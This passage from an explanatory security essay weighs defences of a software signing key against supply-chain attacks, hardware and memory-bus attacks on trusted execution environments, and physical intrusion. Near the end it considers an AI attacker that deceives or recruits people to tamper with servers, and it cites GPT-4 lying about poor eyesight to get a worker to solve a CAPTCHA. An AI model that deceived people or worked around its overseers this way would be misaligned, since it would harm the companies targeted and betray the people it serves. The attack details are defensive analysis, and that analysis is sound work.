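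The cockpit rule also had a side effect. Swapping one person for another keeps the door open for longer than letting one person out, which gives a hijacker in the cabin more time to get in. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a pilot is an insider, *p*₁ the chance that a hijacker gets in when one person may stay alone, and *p*₂ the chance that he gets in under the two-person rule. If all three are small, Kammüller and Kerber's comparison comes to

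> Risk without the rule ≈ *p*₀ + *p*₁
>
> Risk with the rule = *p*₂

The rule reduces the total risk only if *p*₂ − *p*₁, the added danger from hijackers, is smaller than *p*₀. This condition is too lenient, because it again assumes that an insider who is not alone can do no harm. If he would still succeed with probability *q*, the added danger has to be smaller than (1 − *q*)*p*₀. Kammüller and Kerber say there is no reliable way to determine probabilities this small. Some German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, two years after its introduction. One of its disadvantages was that the door stayed open longer.

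## Supply chains: attacks that arrive through trusted suppliers

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, component or update that the target trusts. Even if all five administrators in the signing-key example were honest and careful, the company could still sign a release containing malicious code that one of its build tools had inserted.

A malicious update from a trusted supplier gets past firewalls and login checks because they block what the company doesn't expect, and the update comes from the usual source with the supplier's real signature. It often installs automatically, too. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed the kit. Because developers install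 it on their own machines, outside those environments, the isolation didn't protect them.

An attacker who corrupts one supplier can also reach many companies at once. In the invented prices used earlier, corrupting a supplier cost $2 million and deceiving the help desk cost $50,000. If the attacker can use the same supplier against 100 companies, the cost falls to $20,000 per company, less than deceiving the help desk. The criminal with $100,000 still can't pay $2 million up front, but some suppliers are volunteers, and a volunteer's stolen password would cost him far less.

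### Thompson's compiler

A customer who wants to check a supplier's software will usually read its source code, the text that programmers write. Computers run something else, the binary, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could add a flaw that no reading of the source would reveal. He got there in three steps:

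1. He wrote a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.
2. He pointed out that a compiler can know things that its source no longer contains. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version compiles the next. To teach it a new symbol for the tab character numbered 11, they first write "11" in the source. Once they have a binary that knows the symbol, they can write the symbol in the source instead. The number then survives only in the binary, which passes it on to every later version.
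3. He taught the compiler a back door in the same way. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. When it compiled its own source, it added both of these changes again. He then deleted the changes from the source.

After that, someone could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source wouldn't help, because the old binary would put the back door into the new one. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that flaws at lower levels, such as a processor's built-in microcode, would be even harder to detect.

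Thompson actually built this compiler. The programmer Russ Cox got the code from him and ran it for research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code dates from 1975 or earlier and consists of 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the compiler, and a bug in the back door made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually got back to a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never worked out what had been wrong.

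### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect the attack. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its supposed source, and *T* a second compiler from somebody else. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* supposedly compiled itself, the test is:

> *B* = c(*s*, *T*)
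>
> *C* = c(*s*, *B*)
>
> If *C* and *A* are identical, bit for bit, then *A* matches *s*.

Comparing *B* with *A* directly would reveal little, because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But *B* and an uncompromised *A* should both behave as *s* specifies, whichever compiler produced them, so they should produce the same output from the same input. An uncompromised *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*, so *C*, which *B* produces from *s*, should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's back door, *C* will lack it and the files will differ.

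Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in wide use, and a small one with a deliberate back door. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Nothing in *T*, or in the machine it runs on, interferes with this particular compilation. *T* may be malicious in other ways.
- *T* interprets the programming language as *s* requires.
- The compiler that *s* describes always gives the same output for the same input.
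- The tester has the real source and the binary that people actually run, and an honest tool for comparing files.

The attacker's best countermeasure is to corrupt *T* in exactly the same way as *A*. But he usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can use several or write a private one. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of having corrupted each of three compilers, he would escape all three tests only 0.1% of the time. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in security, because the attacker has to cover every possibility.

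The developers of the Go programming language avoid the problem differently. According to research!rsc, they never require the compiler to compile itself. Each version builds from an earlier one, back to a version written in C, and anyone can repeat the whole chain. Anyone who does so needs a C compiler to start, and could check that compiler by Wheeler's method.

Double-compiling shows only that the binary matches the source. If the source contains a back door, *C* and *A* will still match, and both will contain the back door. Somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is acceptable.

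### SolarWinds: trust in a vendor's build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. According to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers tampered with the automated system that turns source code into finished software. They did not change the source repository, so the malicious code appeared only in the finished product. Because SolarWinds then signed and shipped that product itself, the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key.

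The attackers had been inside the company for at least nine months before they tested the method in October 2019, and the malicious updates went out between March and June 2020. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that December that the spying had gone unnoticed for almost nine months. SecurityWeek reported that the United States and others attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied involvement.

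Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a malicious SolarWinds update, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the malicious code couldn't contact the attackers. Network records suggest that the attackers followed up on very few of the rest. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, but the US government's count was similar, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021).

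So fewer than one in 180 of these downloads led to a break-in. That average doesn't tell us any particular customer's risk, because the attackers chose whom to exploit. The US Treasury, one of their targets, presumably faced a much higher risk than a small business running the same update.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. To tamper with the build undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. The comparison would not catch malicious code in the source, because all three environments would build the same code.

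### XZ Utils: trust in a volunteer

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes in 2021. The next year, other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. Tan became a maintainer and started publishing releases.

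In February 2024, Tan published a release with a back door. On some Linux servers, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Like an infiltrator in a company, Tan had spent more than two years doing honest work to get the authority to approve changes.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time, and he traced the cause. He disclosed the back door on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most of their users run on servers.

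Freund's skill helped him find the back door, but he wasn't looking for one. As with Thompson's compiler, the attacker's clumsy work gave someone a reason to investigate. A back door that didn't slow anything down might still be there, so nobody can tell from cases like this how often the method succeeds.

### Bybit: trust in a screen

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several Bybit employees had to approve each transfer from Bybit's wallet, and they did so through a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and added malicious code to the page that activated only for Bybit's wallet.

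The approvers saw a routine transfer on the page, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices that held their signing keys kept the keys secret throughout, but displayed the transaction in a form that was hard for a person to interpret.

At the company with the signing key, a second approver who checks each release on a separate machine could compute the file's digest and compare it with the one the developers sent him through another channel. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

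### TanStack: malicious packages with valid provenance

Programmers usually build software using ready-made packages from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Attackers often use stolen maintainer accounts to publish malicious versions of these packages. In May 2026, attackers used one account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026).

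In August, a self-spreading program called ChainDrop reached some of the most popular packages on npm. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 400 packages, while the title of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' usual monthly total, not the number of people who installed a malicious version.

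An attack on May 11 was smaller but probably matters more for defenders, because the attackers got past a check meant to catch stolen accounts. Its first target was TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript packages. TanStack published its packages with signed provenance, a record of which source and which build system produced each file. An attacker who steals a password and publishes a file by hand can't produce a valid record for it. SLSA (2026), a project that sets graded standards for such records, describes how the attackers got valid ones anyway:

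1. They proposed a change to the project. An automated test then ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. Their code planted a malicious file in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release system also used.
3. The release system loaded that file. The malicious code then copied the system's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish.

Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, and every provenance record correctly named TanStack's repository and release system. The malicious code stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages. An outside researcher spotted the attack within about 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*.

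The security company StepSecurity said that the packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 records, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). SLSA accepts that the signatures were valid but says that the build platform never met Level 3, which requires that no build can poison another's cache or reach the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, which doesn't require that isolation. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the distinction is real, because a customer who checks only the signature can't tell how well the platform kept builds apart.

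TanStack's tests caught a problem and both release runs failed, but the malicious code had already published the packages. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed run, which could have exposed the attack within minutes.

### What each check verifies

**Signed provenance** verifies where a file came from, which stops an impostor who can't use the real build system. At SLSA Level 2, the customer still trusts every developer who can influence the build. Level 3 shifts that trust to the build platform and, on GitHub, also to whoever controls the shared build instructions. SLSA says that the trust root "moves rather than disappears". Its standard for source code adds a record of who reviewed each change, but the record can't show whether the reviewer was honest or paying attention.

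**Reproducible builds** let outsiders check that a binary matches its source. The developers arrange the build so that the same source always produces an identical file, and outsiders rebuild it on their own machines and compare the results. They still have to trust the source and, unless they also use double-compiling, their compilers, since a back door shared by those compilers would produce the same compromised file on every machine. The method also depends on someone making the comparison, and Tanglao (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, quotes Cox's remark that, even for open-source systems, "approximately no one checks" that binaries match the source.

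**Dependency pinning** verifies that a component hasn't changed since the company chose it. The company records each component's digest, and its build system rejects any file whose digest doesn't match. This stops new malicious versions from arriving automatically, but the company still has to trust whoever chose the pinned version and whoever approves the next one.

A company that pins its components can also wait before accepting new versions. Researchers detected the malicious Tensorlake release after about 11 minutes. PyPI quarantined a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework after 31 minutes and removed a second one after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). Waiting one day would have protected a company from these attacks and the TanStack attack, but not from the XZ Utils or SolarWinds attacks.

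Waiting to install new versions works worst against attackers who hide carefully. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes packages that split malicious code between two accounts and unlocked it only inside a real project. The campaign had run for nearly ten weeks when the security firm Island published its findings, though each package had at most a few hundred downloads. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer when the new version fixes them.

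**Component inventories**, which the industry calls software bills of materials, list what a product contains. They help a company quickly check whether it uses a component that someone else has found to be malicious. They don't show whether a component is safe, and the company has to trust that the list is complete.

With hindsight, it is possible to estimate what the first three checks would have done in each case. (An inventory would have helped only after discovery.)

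| Case | Provenance | Independent rebuild | Pinning and a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Probably not, since the real build system made the files | Yes | No |
| XZ Utils | No, since an authorized maintainer made the release | Only by comparing the release with the public repository | No |
| Bybit | Yes, if something had checked the web page's code | Yes, if someone had compared the live page with its public source | No, since the browser loaded the page afresh |
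| TanStack | No | Yes | Yes |

In the XZ case, Tan left part of the back door out of the public repository and added it only to the release files. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra part. But Tan could have put everything in the repository, at a greater risk that someone would notice, and then every technical check would have passed. These checks all rely on the person who accepts a change into the source being honest and understanding it, and in this case that person was the attacker.

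A company could review its suppliers' changes itself instead of trusting their maintainers. If it uses 1,000 components, each updated ten times a year, and each update takes an hour to review, the work takes 10,000 hours a year, or five or six people working full time. Even then, an hour is probably too little to find a well-hidden back door. If the signing system used only 20 components, reviewing their updates would take 200 hours a year. Removing components from that system is therefore one of the more useful things a purely technical defender can do about suppliers.

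### Chips and boards

Checking hardware is much harder than checking software. A computer can compare two files bit for bit in seconds, and if they match, a test of one applies to the other. Wheeler explains that this doesn't work for chips because small physical defects make even two untampered chips slightly different. Seeing the circuits also takes equipment such as an electron microscope. The tester needs to know what the chip should look like, but manufacturers change designs during production and often keep the details secret, even from the designers.

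Finding one chip safe also doesn't show that the next one is, and a thorough examination usually destroys the chip. Suppose a supplier ships 1,000 security modules and an attacker has altered one of them. A tester who takes apart 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it and uses up all 50. If the attacker alters only the module addressed to the company with the signing key, tests on other customers' modules won't find it.

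Circuit boards are easier to check, because an inspector can photograph or X-ray them and compare the images with the design. But a board may hold hundreds of parts, and a part that looks right can still contain a different chip.

There is good evidence that governments have tampered with hardware. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used an internal CIA history to show that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged the machines it sold to other governments. A leaked US National Security Agency document describes staff opening shipments of network equipment to install implants. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded in Lebanon, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation.

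The best-known claim about computer boards is a still unproven 2018 report by Bloomberg Businessweek. It said that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The evidence for rigged suppliers and intercepted shipments is therefore much stronger than the evidence for spy chips added at the factory, perhaps partly because such chips would be hard to find.

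Since the company can't inspect its security modules properly, it could use two from different makers, each with its own key. Customers' machines would then accept a release only if it carried both signatures. If the chance of a supplier attack is 4%, the figure invented earlier, the chance of an attack through both makers would be 0.16% if the two were independent, but they might buy chips from the same factory. Even uncompromised modules would both sign a malicious file if the build system sent it to them.

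## Physical access, tampering and force

Buying two security modules from different makers protects the signing key against one corrupt supplier, but someone who reaches the rack may be able to attack both. Physical attacks differ mainly in how close the attacker has to get and how long he can stay.

An attacker with a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover a secret from a nearby device without touching it, because circuits give off radio waves and sound that vary with what they are computing. In 2013, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer extracted encryption keys from laptops by recording the faint noise the electronics made while decrypting messages. A software update fixed that leak. Distance and shielding generally weaken such signals.

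With a few minutes alone at a machine, an attacker can attach a device that records keystrokes or loads malicious software. The seL4 proof doesn't cover such attacks because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The attacker doesn't have to visit in person, because even an isolated network needs repairs and updates, and the people who bring those in can also bring in an attack. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control network had no internet connection. It infected companies that worked with the plant, and people then carried it in, probably on USB drives. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

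An attacker who steals or owns a machine has time to take it apart. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so it protects a laptop only if the laptop limits wrong guesses. An attacker could reset that limit by restoring the laptop's stored state from before the guesses, and some laptops use a counter that can only go up to prevent this. *Hello Again* (2026) describes weaknesses in how Intel and AMD systems use that counter. The researchers exploited them with a custom circuit board, after considerable work on the electronics and on each manufacturer's chips.

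An attacker using force can destroy the building or cut off its power without going inside. In April 2013, someone with a rifle disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and police have never announced an arrest. Force rarely gives the attacker a secret, so its main danger here is that it could leave the company unable to sign anything, including urgent security fixes.

### How confidential computing works

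Confidential computing is meant to let companies keep their data on rented servers in someone else's building without trusting the servers' owner. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's operating system can't read. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a share of a real one.

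The first part of the protection is memory encryption. Data leaves the processor for separate memory modules, so the processor encrypts it on the way out and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that never leaves the chip:

> ciphertext = Encrypt(key, memory address, data)

The second part is remote attestation, which lets a distant customer check what the server is running. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes the usual design. The processor measures the program and the state of the machine, then signs the result with an attestation key derived from a secret in the hardware:

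> report = Sign(attestation key, digest of the program, state of the machine)

The chip's maker certifies the attestation key. The company with the signing key could therefore rent a server, check that the report comes from a genuine, up-to-date chip running the right program, and only then send the signing key.

### Cheap hardware on the memory bus

The memory bus connects the processor to its memory. An attacker can watch or alter what passes through it by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used access to the bus to see which memory addresses a protected program was using, because the processor didn't encrypt them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Three attacks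 published in 2025 reduced that to an amount a hobbyist can afford.

| Attack | What the interposer does | What it broke | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | SGX and SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Records encrypted data on older (DDR4) memory | SGX, including its attestation keys | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted data on newer (DDR5) memory | SGX and TDX, including their attestation keys, and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

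The price of the Battering RAM equipment comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, and the price of the WireTap equipment comes from Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*. Neither price includes the months of expert work.

All three attacks work without breaking the cipher because the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who records bus traffic can't read a value directly, but he can tell when it recurs at an address. If the program uses only a few possible values at that address, he can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and look up each one he sees.

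Chuang and colleagues used this method to attack the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To make a digital signature, the program uses a secret number, whose digits determine which table entries it looks up. The researchers recovered this number from a single signature by matching ciphertexts to table entries, and used it to calculate the program's own key. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report. One forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

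The team also attacked real applications. They passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing with a report from a different computer, while running the work without protection. One affected application was a chat interface for a language model, so a user could have checked the report, found it valid, and typed private messages into an unprotected machine.

An older version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption every time it wrote to memory, so the same data looked different each time. Intel dropped this on servers to protect far more memory, up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update. Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for a hardware fix.

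### "Outside the threat model"

In response to the first two attacks, Intel repeated its 2021 position that physical interposers are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and said it would not list the problem in the public catalog of security flaws. It also pointed to an optional integrity check on newer processors that helps against Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

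The makers are being consistent, and a product that claims to stop only remote attackers hasn't failed when a physical attack succeeds. But "out of scope" describes what a company takes responsibility for, and it can choose to do more. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the same threat model, yet AMD released fixes for it. A firmware update could fix that flaw, whereas fixing deterministic encryption probably requires a new chip.

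Whether the reply should satisfy a customer depends on which attackers the customer is worried about. If the customer is a company running its signing program on a rented server, confidential computing still protects it from a hacker who takes over the cloud provider's software and from a provider's administrator who works remotely. It doesn't protect the company from a technician with a key to the room, so the company has to trust the provider's hiring, locks and cameras. That trust may be reasonable with a large provider, but a guarantee that depends on it is much weaker than one that requires no trust in the provider.

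The need for physical access offers little protection when strangers own the hardware. Some blockchain networks let anyone host a machine if it passes attestation, so the host may be the attacker. He can buy a server and attack it at home for as long as he likes. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one node of the Secret network, which gave them the master key that all of its nodes share.

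Customers can respond by checking who runs the machine as well as what software it runs. In Sakurai's design, an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the customer accepts a report only from a processor with such a certificate. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Flashbots, which develops one of the systems Chuang and colleagues attacked in the lab, says its live system already allows operators only in vetted cloud environments.

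This defeats the server in the garage, but Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. The certificate also identifies a chip, not its location, so if someone carries a server out of the building, its certificate stays valid until the organization notices and revokes it.

### Tamper-responding hardware

Better hardware security modules enclose the processor and its memory in a sealed case, with sensors that monitor for drilling, opening, and unusual temperatures or voltages. If a sensor triggers, the module erases its keys. A server's memory sits in open sockets where an attacker can easily fit an interposer, so the company should keep its signing key in a module rather than in a rented server's memory.

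The module protects the key only if its designers anticipated the attack, the sensors have power, and the erasure finishes before the attacker gets through. An attacker who only wants to stop the company from signing can trigger the sensors and erase the key. The company therefore needs a backup of the key, which somebody else might steal.

### Guards at Y-12

Guards are supposed to keep people away from the hardware. One of the best-documented failures happened at Y-12, a complex in Tennessee where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the uranium storage building. They had no inside help and little equipment.

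The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found "multiple system failures on several levels" and "troubling displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms. A security camera had been out of order for about six months, according to Oak Ridge Today. According to POGO's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds*, which quotes the report, one guard turned off an alarm without looking for its cause. Others heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance, because maintenance workers sometimes arrived at night "without warning".

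The guards had the same base-rate problem as a company looking for malicious insiders. If nearly every alarm and strange noise turns out to be harmless, people stop checking. A site can reduce false alarms by repairing faulty sensors and requiring workers to announce their visits, so that the remaining alarms and unexpected noises are more likely to indicate an intruder.

Tests of the guards should reveal such problems, but people can undermine the tests too. That August, a federal inspector at Y-12 found a copy of a security knowledge test in the patrol vehicle of the guard force official escorting him. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, guards were due to take the test the next day, and the inspectors had to rewrite it. A company that pays testers to try to enter its data center should therefore not tell the guards when the testers are coming.

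The Y-12 break-in shows that an expensive system of guards and sensors can fail against amateurs, but one site can't show how often that happens. The activists also wanted publicity, so they had no need to escape.

### Drone strikes and distance

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these were meant to keep out intruders.

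Cloud providers prepare for the loss of a building by spreading each region over several zones. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. That distance helps against a fire or a local power failure, but one military campaign can easily hit several zones that close together. Drone strikes took two of the three AWS zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, but the design allowed for losing only one.

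Six months later, AWS said it had "exhausted every option" and could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report, adds that most customers in the Emirates had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Keeping copies in different places can therefore protect data from physical attack, if the copies are far enough apart and the customer makes them in time.

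Copies of a secret are a mixed blessing, because each one is also something to steal. A company can instead split a signing key into three shares, keep each at a different site, and require any two to produce a signature. Suppose each site has an independent 2% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction over some period (invented figures):

| Arrangement | Attacker gets the key | Company can no longer sign |
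|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 1% |
| A full copy at each of three sites | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The shares improve on a single site in both respects. But the figures depend on the sites being independent. If the company had put one share in each of the three zones in the Emirates, the strikes could have stopped it from signing. Three sites that use the same guard contractor are similarly vulnerable to theft.

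### Does physical attack scale?

The best argument for ignoring physical routes is that few attackers will use them. A software exploit costs about the same to use against a thousand companies as against one, and the attacker can stay in a country that won't extradite him. Each break-in takes days of preparation and requires someone to travel and risk arrest. If the chance of arrest is 10% per break-in, a burglar has only a 12% chance of completing 20 without being arrested. At an invented price of $5 million each, those 20 break-ins would cost $100 million.

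This is a good reason for most companies not to worry much about burglars, but a physical attack can scale when it yields a secret that many systems trust. An attacker who steals a company's signing key needs to break in only once and can then use the key against every customer's machine. Similarly, an attacker can use a memory-bus attack to extract a key from a server they own, without trespassing, and then use that key to forge reports for remote customers repeatedly.

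An AI attacker has nobody of its own to send, so it would have to hire or deceive people. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because strangers do take physical jobs from distant employers. Christina Chapman kept laptops running in her home for North Korean workers abroad. In 2024, a group of men burned down a London warehouse linked to Ukraine, and their ringleader had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram. An AI can also send messages and payments. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4, with researchers' help, got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it after it claimed to have poor eyesight.

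There seems to be no public case of an AI hiring someone to break into a building or tamper with a server. The earlier experiments with AI callers and persuaders are weak evidence here, because their participants had little to lose. In the human cases, Chapman went to prison and the ringleader in London got 17 years. Such sentences should deter some recruits, even if they don't deter the employer.

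Recruiting openly also attracts attention. If an AI wrote to 10,000 strangers, and one in 1,000 accepted while one in 100 told the police, it would get ten recruits and 100 reports. The recruits would probably be people willing to set a fire or look after a laptop, and few of them could attach an interposer to a running server. An AI might be able to talk an unskilled person through such work, but nobody has publicly tested this.

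Deception looks more promising for an AI than open recruitment, because a technician who thinks he has an ordinary job has nothing to report and no reason to look nervous. Suppose an AI poses as the company and orders a contractor to replace a part in the signing server. The technician would arrive with a real badge and real tools. The guards at Y-12 mistook hammering at night for maintenance, so they probably wouldn't have stopped him. The company can protect itself by having two employees confirm every visit through a channel the contractor doesn't control and then stay with the technician while he works. This takes little effort for one rack that needs a few visits a year, but it would be much harder for a cloud provider with thousands of repairs a week.

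## Whether attackers search across every channel

The cost model assumed an attacker who knows every route to the signing key and always takes the cheapest. Real attackers may know only one kind of attack, or give up when it stops working. An uncovered channel is much less dangerous if few attackers think of using it, so premise 3 needs separate evidence.

### Recorded breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. Almost a hundred organizations contributed data, including investigators, insurance brokers and police forces.

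Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches. Abuse of credentials such as stolen passwords, the most common way in the year before, fell to 13%. But 62% of breaches involved a "human element", and 48% involved a third party, such as a supplier.

These figures add up to far more than 100% because they measure different things. The 31% and 13% describe the attacker's first step, while the 62% and 48% cover anything that played a part in the breach. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a supplier's product and then phishes an administrator, that breach can count toward the 31%, the 62% and the 48%. At least 10% of breaches must have involved both a human element and a third party, since those two shares add up to 110%. Verizon also left mistakes and misuse of access out of the first-step figures, which reduced the total to 19,905 breaches, so those figures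 can't show whether attackers use insiders more or less often than software.

"Human element" also covers more than deception. Verizon's 2024 report used the phrase for breaches in which someone fell for a trick or made an error, but not for deliberate misuse. If the 2026 figure is based on the same definition, it includes breaches in which no attacker chose a route, such as an employee emailing a customer list to the wrong address, and excludes the bribed support agents at Coinbase.

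Figures like the 62% don't show that humans are the weakest link, although people often quote them for that purpose, because they leave out the number of failed attempts and the cost of each attempt. Suppose attackers send a million phishing emails and get into 100 companies, and also make 1,000 attempts to exploit a software flaw and get into 50. Two thirds of the breaches then start with phishing, although each attempt on the software is 500 times as likely to work. If an email costs $0.03 and an attempt on the software costs $1,000, phishing costs $300 per company breached and exploitation costs $20,000. In this example, software is the weakest link if that means the likeliest to fail, and humans are if it means the cheapest to break. For the same reason, the 31% doesn't show that software is the weakest link.

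Breaches that nobody noticed are missing too, and these probably include many by patient attackers like those who spent months inside SolarWinds.

The change from one year to the next is more informative. The median company had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Companies fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers also exploited more flaws that year, as we would expect if they follow the easiest route. However, the figures would look the same if each attacker stuck to one method and those who exploit software had more success. Verizon counts breaches and doesn't track whether individual attackers switch methods.

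The data also mostly predate the AI models that are best at finding flaws. Attackers were already using AI, and the median attacker researched or used AI help with 15 documented techniques. But fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example, so these attackers seem to have used AI mainly for familiar things rather than to find new routes.

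### Displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when an offender moves to another place, time, target or method because the first has become harder. British card fraud, for example, moved online and abroad after banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards. The chip made a card hard to copy, but online shops required only the numbers printed on it, and a copied magnetic stripe still worked in some other countries. Some of the rise in online fraud would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more.

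Card fraud may not be typical. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit with measures such as better locks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations that could reveal it. In 27%, crime also fell among places or targets that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a fuller comparison, displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of policing in particular neighborhoods, likewise found displacement "far from inevitable".

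According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the 26% is the share of observations for which two reviewers recorded the evidence as "consistent with" displacement, and the percentages are only a general guide. It is not the share of offenders who switch. Evaluators also find mainly what they look for, which is usually crime in nearby streets. A count of burglaries in the next neighborhood won't detect a burglar who switches to phone fraud, which is the kind of move that matters here.

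A simple formula shows how much switching matters to a scoped defense. Let *d* be the share of blocked attackers who try another route, and let *r* be their success rate there divided by their success rate on the route they lost. Then

> Share of the benefit that remains = 1 − *d* × *r*

The defense keeps 87.5% of its benefit if a quarter of the attackers it blocks switch to another channel and succeed half as often as they did before, but none if all of them switch and succeed just as often.

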